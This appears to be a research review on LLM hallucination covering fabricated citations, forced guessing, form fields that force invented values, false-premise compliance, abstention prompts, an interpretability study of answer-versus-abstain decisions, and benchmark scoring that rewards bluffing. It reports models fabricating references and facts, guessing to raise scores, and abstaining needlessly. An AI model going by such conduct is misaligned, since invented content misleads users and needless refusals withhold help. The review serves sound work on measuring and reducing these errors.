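A request for eight references is like a length target but stricter, because a model can reach 500 words with vague remarks, while each reference needs a title, authors and a year that match a real work. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026) tested four older models, without access to a search engine, on 144 research questions from six areas, from medicine to the humanities. The basic prompt asked for one academic paragraph with exactly five references. Another prompt asked for a survey of related work with eight references, organised into three or four categories.

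A program compared the 17,443 references that the models produced across all the prompts with the records in two scholarly databases, Crossref and Semantic Scholar. It scored the similarity between a reference and its closest match:

s = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

The program counted a reference as real if it scored at least 0.85 and as fabricated if it scored below 0.60. It left the rest unresolved, which was 36% to 61% of references, depending on the model and prompt. When the researchers checked 100 references by hand, they found that 16 of the 35 unresolved ones were fabricated and only four were real, so the counts of fabricated references are probably too low.

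Multiplying the published rates by the average number of references per answer gives the following averages:

| Model | Real, 5 requested | Real, 8 requested | Fabricated, 5 requested | Fabricated, 8 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 4.0 |

When asked for more references, Claude Sonnet produced twice as many real ones, and the share of real ones rose from 38.1% to 47.5%. It still produced more fabricated references per answer because the list was longer. Llama produced no additional real references and nearly twice as many fabricated ones. Qwen produced fewer real references than before. This pattern would be expected if Claude Sonnet could recall more real papers and the two small models could not.

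However, the format changed along with the number of references. The survey format may have helped Claude Sonnet, since an overview lets a model cite a field's best-known works, but it may have hurt Qwen by requiring it to fill several categories. A cleaner experiment would ask for five and for eight references in prompts that were otherwise identical.

These models are also well behind the current ones, and newer models fabricate far fewer references. In the best-known early measurement, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 for short literature reviews on 42 topics. Meiklejohn reports in *Science at LLM Speed* that they checked 636 citations and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its citations and GPT-4 18%. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that fabricated citations had become rare,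 though some models still produce them. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on their study, Turner (2026) puts the fabrication rate of the best current models at or close to zero.

Assuming each of the two older models wrote one review per topic, the reviews averaged between seven and eight citations, about as many as the survey prompt requested. The best models evidently no longer invent works when asked for a list of that size on topics of this kind. But a fixed number becomes a problem when it exceeds the number of real items the model can recall or find. A request for 50 papers on a subject that has only 20 would be a much harder test than a short literature review.

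Improvement in the newest models also takes time to reach published work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 references to works that do not exist. Those papers predate the models that Queen and Zou praise. The fabricated references were more common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and in manuscripts whose language suggested AI assistance. The audit measures how often fabricated references get into the literature, but not how many appeared because someone had asked for a certain number of references.

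Search tools change the kind of error that asking for a fixed number of references is likely to cause. Aaron Tay, a university librarian, tested 100 references from academic search services and, like earlier studies, found that these services almost never invent a paper. They retrieve real papers, and ordinary program code, not the language model, verifies each citation. The remaining errors are small mistakes in bibliographic details and real papers that do not support the claim beside them. If a user asks for eight papers, such a service can always supply eight real ones, but only five may be relevant. The other three would mislead the reader even though they exist.

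### Fitting the request to the material

The word-count experiment does not give a single safe length, because accuracy depended more on the subject than on the number of words. GPT-4o was more accurate in 500 words about things such as the Hendra virus (96.9%) than in 100 words about a person (94.5%). It therefore makes sense to set the length by how much reliable material exists on the subject. There may be more than enough for 500 words about a prominent scientist, but too little for even 100 about a district judge.

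One way to find the limit is to ask for a short version, then a longer one, and check the claims that appear only in the longer one. In the illustration, those claims were nearly twice as likely to be false. A contradiction between the versions, such as the two dates for Kakru's appointment, reveals an error without any search, though it doesn't show which version is right. In the illustration, stopping at the short version avoids about four errors but loses about 36 true claims, most of which the reader can keep by checking the longer version instead.

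A user who needs a certain number of words can widen the subject instead. The most direct evidence is the comparison between one topic and two, where covering two topics gained two to three points for answers of equal length. The choice of topic seems to matter even more. Early life combined with career reached 88.27%, while early life combined with personal life reached 85.35%. If each topic yields a similar number of claims, text about careers scored almost six points higher than text about personal lives, which is more than the biographies lost between 100 and 500 words. One likely reason is that public sources describe careers more fully than private lives.

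Zhao, Tang and Qian found a much larger effect when they narrowed a request. They still asked for five references but required publication dates within a certain period, typically five years, that ended in 2025. Claude Sonnet's share of real references fell from 38.1% to 11.9%, and GPT-4o's from 23.5% to 1.9%. The references nearly always had dates within the required period, even when the program could not confirm the works. Because the periods were recent, the result combines the effect of a narrower request with the effect of asking for material the models had barely seen in training. Either way, the models had fewer real references to draw on, while the number requested stayed the same. Widening a request doesn't help someone who specifically needs recent papers or an account of a person's childhood.

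In those cases, the user can supply the missing material. If the prompt includes documents on the childhood, the model no longer has to rely on what it learned in training. Models still fabricate with documents in the prompt, however. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), a study for the company Kamiwaza AI, tested 35 open models on documents generated from a database, so that the correct answers were known in advance. Some questions were about people and things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details that particular documents left out. With 32,000 tokens of documents, roughly 24,000 words, the best model fabricated answers to 1.19% of these questions, and other leading models did so for 5% to 7%.

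Models fabricated more when given more documents. With 128,000 tokens, the lowest fabrication rate nearly tripled, and with 200,000, every model's rate exceeded 10%. Part of this increase may come from a change in which models were tested, because only 11 of the 35 took the longest test, and GLM 4.5, which had a rate of less than 2% on the shortest, was not among them. Still, the result is a reason to supply the relevant pages and not a whole archive. Earlier text made no difference to GPT-4o's biographies, but that text was a few hundred words at most, so the two findings don't conflict.

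A model could be good at finding facts and still invent them. Qwen3 235B answered about 89% of all questions correctly on the shortest test, yet it fabricated answers to more than 20% of the questions about missing information. A user who supplies two pages and asks for a ten-page report is also asking for information that the documents do not contain. Roig's questions did not test length targets, so they do not show how often a model would pad such a report with invented details. But they do suggest that the requested length should suit the documents, even when the documents are good.

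Finally, the user can allow the answer to fall short. "Up to eight references, fewer if you cannot recall eight real ones" sets a maximum but no minimum, and "no more than 500 words" does the same for length. The older models in the reference experiment did not stop on their own when they ran out of real references. With the survey format, the date limit and a third restriction combined, GPT-4o still produced an average of 7.4 of the eight references requested, although only 0.5% of them matched a real work. All the prompts specified an exact number, so the experiment does not show how much allowing fewer would have helped. Comparing "exactly eight" with "up to eight" on the same questions would measure that. The comparison would also have to count the real references lost, because a model allowed to stop early might give four when it could have recalled six.

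## Deciding whether "I don't know" is an allowed answer

A model writing a 500-word biography can leave out a doubtful date. When someone asks for the date itself, the model has to give one or abstain, and the wording of the request can make either response more likely.

### Telling a model to guess

Kalai and colleagues ran the most direct test of pushing a model to answer. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 4,326 short factual questions, such as the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. In one condition they asked only the question, and in the other they added that abstaining would earn nothing and told the model to make its best guess. They did the same with o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model.

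| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The instruction reduced GPT-5-mini's abstentions by 61.7 percentage points. Right answers rose by 5.8 points and wrong answers by 55.9, or nearly ten additional wrong answers for each additional right one. The hallucination rate rose from 25% to 98%.

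Most of these falsehoods would not have appeared if the model had not been required to answer. GPT-5-mini had also been abstaining mostly on questions it would have gotten wrong. When it was allowed to abstain, 43% of the answers it gave were right, compared with about 9% of the extra guesses it made when it had to answer. Someone who can check guesses easily may still want them, but would have to check about 11 to find one that is right.

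With o4-mini, the instruction changed very little, because the model already guessed at almost everything. Its falsehoods were there before anyone demanded an answer.

Claude Opus 4.5 falls between the two. Kalai and colleagues published only its scores, but the shares follow from them. They scored the same answers twice, first with no penalty for errors and then with one point off for each error. The first score, 0.37, is simply the share of right answers. The second is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones:

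0.07 = 0.37 − wrong, so wrong = 0.30

That leaves about 33% unanswered. When told to guess, Opus got 46% right, so its wrong answers rose from about 30% to at most 54%. It correctly answered at least about a quarter of the questions it had previously left unanswered but now attempted, a much higher share than GPT-5-mini did.

By the same calculation, the unanswered share was roughly 1% for Gemini 3 Pro, 4% for Grok 4 and 7% for GPT-5. Telling these models to guess changed their share of right answers by no more than one percentage point. The instruction therefore does the most harm to models that abstain often. Among more recent models, Gemini 4 Argon would probably be harmed most, because it guessed so rarely on Artificial Analysis' test.

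### Forms with no room for a blank

Software often needs a model to fill in a form instead of writing prose. A developer describes the form in a schema, which lists the fields, marks some as required and may limit a field to fixed values, such as "positive", "negative" and "mixed". In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested what models do when the input contains nothing to put in the fields.

Usman gave 13 models 40 social media posts that came with counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of a single reply. The models had to describe how people were reacting. They answered in prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in every field, or in a form that required a sentiment, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote. The post and the question stayed the same. These are the fabrication rates for six of the models:

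| Model | Prose | Form with a way to abstain | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 provides the clearest evidence that a form can cause fabrication. It invented a reaction in one of 40 prose answers, but did so every time when the form had required fields. Nine of the other 12 models, all open, also reached 100% with required fields, but they had already fabricated in 65% to 100% of their prose answers, so the form raised their rates much less.

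The low rates for Haiku and Opus also have a drawback. Haiku refused to fill in the required form in all 40 attempts and Opus in 39 of 53, mostly by writing prose where the software expected data. A program that reads the form would treat such a reply as a crash.

A model that follows a form with no value for "unknown" has to fabricate, so the 100% fabrication rate measures whether the model followed the form, not whether it could recognise that the replies were missing. GPT-5.5's prose answers suggest that it could. The scoring also differed between formats, with a program counting any concrete value in a form as a fabrication and a language model judging the prose.

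In a second test, Usman gave the four commercial models 20 customer support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 filled in the customer's sentiment on all 20, inferring "frustrated" in one case from a high priority and three earlier contacts. In the required field for a quote, it wrote each time that no quote was available. It also invented complaints on three tickets. A model can write a disclaimer in a required text field, but not in a field restricted to a fixed list without "unknown". When the tickets included a transcript, all four models filled in every field correctly.

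Adding "insufficient evidence" to each list worked for GPT-5.5 and almost always for Opus, but most of the open models ignored the option. Usman then restricted the output of five open models to values the schema allowed, including "insufficient evidence". In about 200 attempts, they used it 12 times for the level of controversy, a less important field, but never for the sentiment, the themes or the quote.

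Telling the models not to infer sentiment was no more reliable. When the fields were required, the instruction made no difference for four of the six models, although Usman made only ten attempts with each. The study is one researcher's work on artificial inputs, and its results vary by subject. For example, Sonnet invented the crowd's reaction in 90% of attempts but never invented anything about the customers.

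Some forms require a substitute value when information is missing. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, has instructions to fill a missing required field with the schema's default value or, if the field has a fixed list of options, the first option. Missing text becomes a row of # signs, which a reader can recognise as a placeholder. But if a list of sentiments begins with "positive", a missing sentiment becomes "positive", and readers can't distinguish it from a real finding.

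### Questions that assume something false

A prompt without required fields can also ask for content that does not exist. One example is a request to summarize the speech in which Einstein accepted the Nobel Prize for relativity. Einstein received the prize for his work on the photoelectric effect. A model can either point this out or make up a summary.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false premises, including this one about Einstein, both on their own and inside a routine task. The task version added background (for example, that the user was a graduate student writing a thesis), specified the output, and discouraged unrequested comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the premises when they appeared alone but only 10.0% inside a task. The figures were 99.0% and 68.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 98.7% and 79.7% for Qwen3.5-Plus, the least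 affected model.

These drops are probably larger than a typical user would see. The team tried up to ten task wordings per premise and reported how many attempts it took before a model went along with the error, so a premise seems to have counted against a model if any wording succeeded. Discouraging a model from commenting is also a way of forcing an answer, since a correction is a comment nobody requested. The experiment does not separate the effect of discouraging comments from that of the task itself.

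Some models accept false premises without any such pressure. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on the user's device. The model invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that do not exist, compared with about 13% for a Llama model. The on-device model refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, so a developer who checked only for unnecessary refusals would have thought it performed very well.

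### When permission is not enough

If forbidding "I don't know" adds falsehoods, allowing it should remove some, but casually permitting it may achieve nothing. In a 2025 paper, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday only "if you know", and it gave wrong dates. They also asked a simpler question, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", again only if it knew. In ten attempts, it answered 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1. Both prompts called for a bare answer, which may have discouraged the model from explaining that it was unsure.

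A firmer instruction did much better in a small test. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions. The supplied text answered ten of them. For the other 40, the text either lacked the answer or contained two contradictory sources, so the models were supposed to abstain. Instructing the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient reduced errors from 30% to zero for GPT-4o, from 38% to zero for GPT-4o-mini and from 50% to 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The instruction also worked when the prompt demanded a confident answer. On the ten questions with such a demand, GPT-4o-mini fabricated five times without the instruction and never with it.

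But with the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each withheld one of the ten answers they could have given. Because each model had only ten such questions, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. Hintsanen also asked 100 general questions with no supporting text. GPT-4o answered every one without the instruction and none with it. The scoring counted every answer as an error, even if it was true, so this test cannot show how many correct answers the instruction prevented.

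Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, ran a larger test with newer models. They took mathematics questions with ten options each, deleted the right option, and told the models to output "ABSTAIN" if none of the remaining options was correct. For each model, they looked only at questions it had solved in every run when the right option was present. Even on these, the nine models chose a wrong option between 8.6% and 45.5% of the time. The rate was 10.2% for GPT-5 and 19.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.

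The wording of the permission to abstain made a large difference. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 32.5% of its questions when told to abstain if uncertain, but on 9.1% when told that there might be no valid option. This is probably because a model that has worked out the answer as 12, and cannot find 12 on the list, may not be uncertain. Changing the stated penalty for a wrong choice had hardly any effect.

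Other models do far worse. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) also deleted the right answer and permitted "none" in the instruction, and its eleven models gave false answers at rates from 12% to 97.5%. General instructions to check facts were also unreliable. Chen and colleagues selected 134 false premises that Qwen3.5-9B had corrected when they were presented alone but accepted inside a task. With an explicit fact-checking instruction, it corrected 20.5% of them. The same instruction did not help Llama 3.1 8B, which corrected 39.6% without it and 38.1% with it.

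### When permission costs correct answers

Allowing "I don't know" can also make models abstain too often. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" as a third option to true/false logic puzzles that all had a definite answer. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On average, the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the puzzles, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. When the team added the same option to four-choice questions on subjects such as science and medicine, accuracy barely changed.

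The team then took the puzzles on which the models had abstained and asked them again without the third option. The models got about 66% right. Ling and colleagues conclude that the abstentions came from a bias and not from inability. But guessing alone would get 50% right. Suppose a model can solve a share k of these puzzles and tosses a coin for the rest:

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66, so k = 0.32

By this rough estimate, the model could have worked out the answer in about a third of the abstentions and would have been guessing at random in the other two thirds. A separate check gave a broadly similar figure. A program that read the models' written reasoning found that the reasoning had reached the right conclusion in 40.6% of the abstentions, though the program makes mistakes.

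When forced to answer these puzzles, the models were therefore wrong about 34% of the time, whereas GPT-5-mini's forced guesses at facts were wrong about 91% of the time. Much of the gap must come from the number of possible answers, since a true/false puzzle has two and a question about a date has hundreds. Forbidding "I don't know" harms accuracy least when there are few possible answers, but an answer that is right by chance is of little use to a reader who wants to rely on it.

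Ling and colleagues also replaced "Unknown" with random words, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", and models chose these almost as often as they had chosen "Unknown". The team take this as evidence that the presence of an extra option triggers abstention, whatever the option means. But in one response the model explained that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty, which suggests that it had worked out what the third option was for. The models also chose "Unknown" much more often on puzzles where it was the right answer, so they were not choosing it blindly.

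In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), models that process images sometimes chose "None of the above" when the right answer was on the list, and often failed to choose it when the right answer was missing. They abstained reliably only when the wrong options came from an unrelated subject. An option to abstain evidently makes abstaining easier, but it doesn't enable a model to recognise when it should abstain.

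A user can ask for both an admission of uncertainty and a guess. One prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) tells the model to begin with "I don't know" when it doesn't know, then add a best guess under a separate label. A guess that the model labels as a guess is not a fabrication. If GPT-5-mini attached this warning to the same questions it had left unanswered, the prompt would keep the extra right answers from guessing and flag the much larger number of wrong ones.

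*Second Guess* (2026) proposes another method, which asks each multiple-choice question once without an "I don't know" option and once with it, and treats any change in the answer as an abstention. Ling and colleagues' results suggest that this would discard many correct answers to true/false puzzles, but it should do less harm with the four-option questions the method uses.

### How a model comes to answer or abstain

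Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside ten models to find out why they answer questions that have no answer. The models have 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Before a model writes its first token, it computes a score for every token it could write. The team identified 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Cannot", and counted all other tokens as the beginning of an answer. They then defined the commit-abstain margin:

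Δ = highest score of any answer token − highest score of any abstention token

A Δ of zero or more favors answering, and a negative Δ favors abstaining. For example, one Qwen model had a Δ of +3.25 on an unanswerable question and answered it. Across all the models, the sign of Δ matched whether the full response answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

Some of the test questions were unanswerable because they concerned unsolved problems or future events, came with a passage that did not contain the answer, or lacked one of the necessary documents. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811. (AUROC is the same measure as the AUC used earlier for length, and 0.5 is chance.) The models therefore had some information about which questions they could not answer, but they still preferred to answer 27% of the unanswerable ones. Model averages ranged from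 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model.

Nguyen and colleagues describe this as failing to act on a signal that is present. That is fair, but the opposite error was about as common: the models favored abstaining on 32% of the answerable questions. They sorted the questions imperfectly but had no general bias toward answering, and a higher threshold for answering would have turned some false answers into needless abstentions.

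To find where the preference arises, the team used the fact that a model computes its scores in steps. The text passes through a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block that processes the result. Every one of these components adds its output to a running total, so the margin is approximately a sum of their contributions:

Δ = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ

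Here each v is the contribution of one component, and κ covers the few terms that belong to none of them. The team attached a dial to every component and trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while applying pressure to turn all the dials up or all of them down. Most dials followed the pressure. The team call the components whose dials resisted it the commit-abstain circuit, which contains a median of 5.2% of all components. Within the circuit, the components they classify as promoting an answer were mostly in earlier layers, and those promoting abstention were mostly in later ones. On this account, a model builds up a preference for answering, and the later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

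The team then intervened in the circuit by amplifying its components. Amplifying the answer-promoting components up to threefold reduced needless abstentions from 32.0% to 21.0% but raised false answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 41.8%. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components reduced false answers to 19.7% but raised needless abstentions to 41.5%. These results are good evidence that the components influence the decision, but simple amplification reduced one type of error only by increasing the other.

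Removing the answer-promoting components caused far more changes from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than from answering to abstaining (3.4%), the opposite of what one would expect. The AUROC also fell by an average of 0.17. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also maintain the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions. If they are right, the components do more than push the model towards answering, and the picture of an early push followed by a late correction is incomplete.

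The most useful result comes from reading the circuit without altering it. The team trained a small separate network to predict from the components' contributions whether a question was answerable. It made the right decision on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margin, and reduced needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The components evidently carry information that is lost when the model adds their contributions together. On question sets outside its training data, the network's advantage shrank to 6.9 points.

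Part of the signal may come from the style of the questions, since a question about an unsolved problem often reads differently from an ordinary one. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) avoided this difference by using 1,000 real questions from the same Reddit forum, half of which rested on a false assumption. Measures of five models' confidence in their answers separated the two halves with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.58, little or no better than chance. Confidence in an answer is not the same as the commit-abstain margin, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a model may have much less signal to act on when flawed questions read like ordinary ones.

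The circuit study also doesn't cover questions that have an answer the model doesn't know, which is where GPT-5-mini fabricated so much. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research that traces some hallucinations to misfires in the circuits that recognise entities, such as people. A familiar name might activate such a circuit even though the model never learned the person's birthday. Such misfiring would explain confident errors about real people better than a test based on unsolved problems can.

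The team also did not vary the demand, so their experiments cannot show whether "make your best guess" acts on the same components. Chen and colleagues came closer to testing this with the 134 premises that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when they were presented alone but accepted inside a task. They measured how low a probability the model assigned to the words of each false claim, and the values in the two conditions were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.96). They infer that the model registers the error in both cases, but the inference is weak because the same words could be equally improbable in both conditions even if the model never registered an error. A comparison with true claims would be a better test.

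Their intervention is more convincing. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal state when it corrected a premise and when it complied, then added that difference back while the model worked on a task. Qwen then corrected 58.2% of the premises it had previously accepted. In a separate comparison, adding the calculated difference restored 50% of corrections, while adding a random one restored only 10%. The task had apparently changed something inside the model that affects whether it objects. However, reversing the change also lowered the model's accuracy on a general knowledge and reasoning test from 77.6% to 61.0%.

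## Scoring answers so that guessing does not pay

A prompt can push a model to guess, and so can a scoring rule that gives a blank answer the same mark as a wrong one.

### Why a blank never wins

Suppose a test awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice on such a test, however little the model knows. They assume that each question has a finite number of plausible answers and that at least one of them is right. The proof then takes three steps:

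1. Abstaining always earns 0, so its expected score is 0.
2. An answer with a probability p of being right earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is p.
3. At least one of the plausible answers is right, so their probabilities cannot all be 0. Some answer therefore has an expected score above 0, and giving it beats abstaining.

If a model has no information about someone's birthday, guessing a random date still scores 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than a blank answer scores.

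The proof identifies the strategy that earns the most points, but it does not show that any model follows it. It also doesn't cover questions whose correct answer is to abstain, which a few tests include. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct option is "I don't know", so guessing has no advantage.

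### What a penalty changes

Now suppose the examiner subtracts L points for a wrong answer and still gives 0 for a blank. The expected score of an answer becomes

p − (1 − p) × L

which is above 0 only when

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is 0, as proved above. The idea goes back at least to a 1970 paper, cited by Kalai and colleagues, on when a recognition system should decline to classify an input.

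Rewarding abstention has the same effect as penalising errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each mark and dividing the result by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, which is the scoring with a penalty of 3. This rescaling never changes which choice has the highest expected score.

A hypothetical 100-question test shows how much the scoring rule matters. Two models take it. Both can answer the same 60 questions correctly, and both have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One model guesses on those 40 and the other abstains.

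| Model | Right | Wrong | Blank | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | 36 | −28 |
| Abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The model that guesses scores eight points higher on plain accuracy, although it has no information that the other model lacks. The two would tie if each wrong answer lost a quarter of a point, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 20%. Even a mild penalty therefore removes the advantage of guesses that are unlikely to be right.

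The same reversal occurs with the two OpenAI models from the guessing experiment. When they received only the questions, o4-mini had the higher accuracy, but subtracting a point for each error gives −56.2 for o4-mini and −4.8 for GPT-5-mini. Answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored zero, higher than either model.

### What popular benchmarks reward

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The nine include multiple-choice exams (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), competition mathematics and the instruction-following test that requires summaries of more than 300 words. Eight of the ten benchmarks came from two leaderboards that combine existing tests, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests models on real programming problems, and Humanity's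 Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its grading instructions assign 3 or 4 to an answer that does not help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair answer with some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could easily score lower than a partly fabricated answer. Language-model graders also sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, which further rewards bluffing.

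Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. This is a poor substitute for counting fabrications, because a model that always stated 0% confidence would get the best possible calibration error if all its answers were wrong and the worst possible if they were all right.

The review covered only ten benchmarks, and the field has changed since. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025, and HELM's full collection of hundreds of tests includes some that accept "I don't know". Still, developers clearly cared about the benchmarks in the review. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, reported results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

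More importantly, a wrong guess does more damage on some tests than on others. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) accepts that an attempt that might fail can be useful in programming, but says a model should never make up factual information. A programmer can run a faulty patch and see it fail, but a wrong date of birth looks just like a right one. The nine benchmarks share a scoring rule that favours guessing, but the review did not test whether a habit of guessing on mathematics problems carries over to questions about people.

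### Printing the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which include the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. A model that is not told the penalty cannot consider it when deciding whether to answer that question. It also does not know how cautious to be, which should depend on the possible harm, since an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. For a penalty of 1, the added text might read that right answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. With no penalty, the added text is the instruction to guess that GPT-5-mini and o4-mini received.

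Stating the scoring rule is useful even when errors carry no penalty, because it separates knowledge from willingness to guess. On questions without the rule, o4-mini appeared to know more than GPT-5-mini, but when both models were told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini did slightly better.

The main experiment tested which scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. In February 2026, the team gave the same 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a simple consistency check. In the check, a model answers each question twice, independently, and then compares the two answers. If they agree, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains.

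Each cell below shows the average score without the check, followed by the score with it.

| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
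| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, for all four models. A developer who went by accuracy alone would therefore have rejected it, even though it removed most of GPT-5's errors. The share of wrong answers, which is the first column minus the second, fell from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5, while the share of right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Roughly four in five of the answers the check withheld were therefore wrong. For the other three models, the proportion was between about two thirds and three quarters.

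The check raised every score when the rule was stated, which Kalai and colleagues offer as the case for open rubrics. The small gains in the no-penalty column, however, come from a second attempt, not from abstaining. The model was instructed never to abstain in that condition, which would make a check that withholds answers pointless, so the team used a different prompt that had the model pick the better of its two answers.

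The second column complicates the argument further, because a penalty of 1 made the check worthwhile even though the models had not been told about it. The penalty itself therefore reversed the developer's incentive, and an examiner could impose one without telling the model. Stating the rule, by contrast, changed the models' answers. Without any check, stating the rule in the prompt raised GPT-5's score under a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, but Gemini 3 Pro's by only 0.03. For GPT-5 and Gemini, the check alone improved scores more than the statement alone, and all four models scored highest with both.

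Stating a higher penalty made the models abstain more, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means the model gave fewer than three right answers for every wrong one. If it had answered only when its actual chance of being right exceeded 75%, it would have given more than three. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, which is the natural reading, although a model that estimated its chances well but ignored the threshold would get the same result. In Kim and Jung's mathematics test, the stated penalty had even less effect.

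The experiment used one set of short questions and the models' default settings, so its results are not a fair ranking of the four models. The check also takes a lot of work, because each question needs two answers and a comparison. Neither limitation affects the main finding about incentives, because each model served as its own control.

### Scores on a test that penalises errors

AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall that supplied the hallucination rates for recent models, has subtracted points for errors since Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025. It launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, and the overall score runs from −100 to 100. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Jackson,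 Keating and colleagues (2025) explain in the accompanying paper that an AI agent writes the questions from reliable sources and people only review them. The researchers penalise wrong guesses because they want the score to reflect how useful a model would be in practice.

At launch, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. For version 1.1, in October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the questions that had become too easy and those it had made public, added new ones and revised faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new version only because the questions are harder, so the launch scores can't be compared with the new ones.

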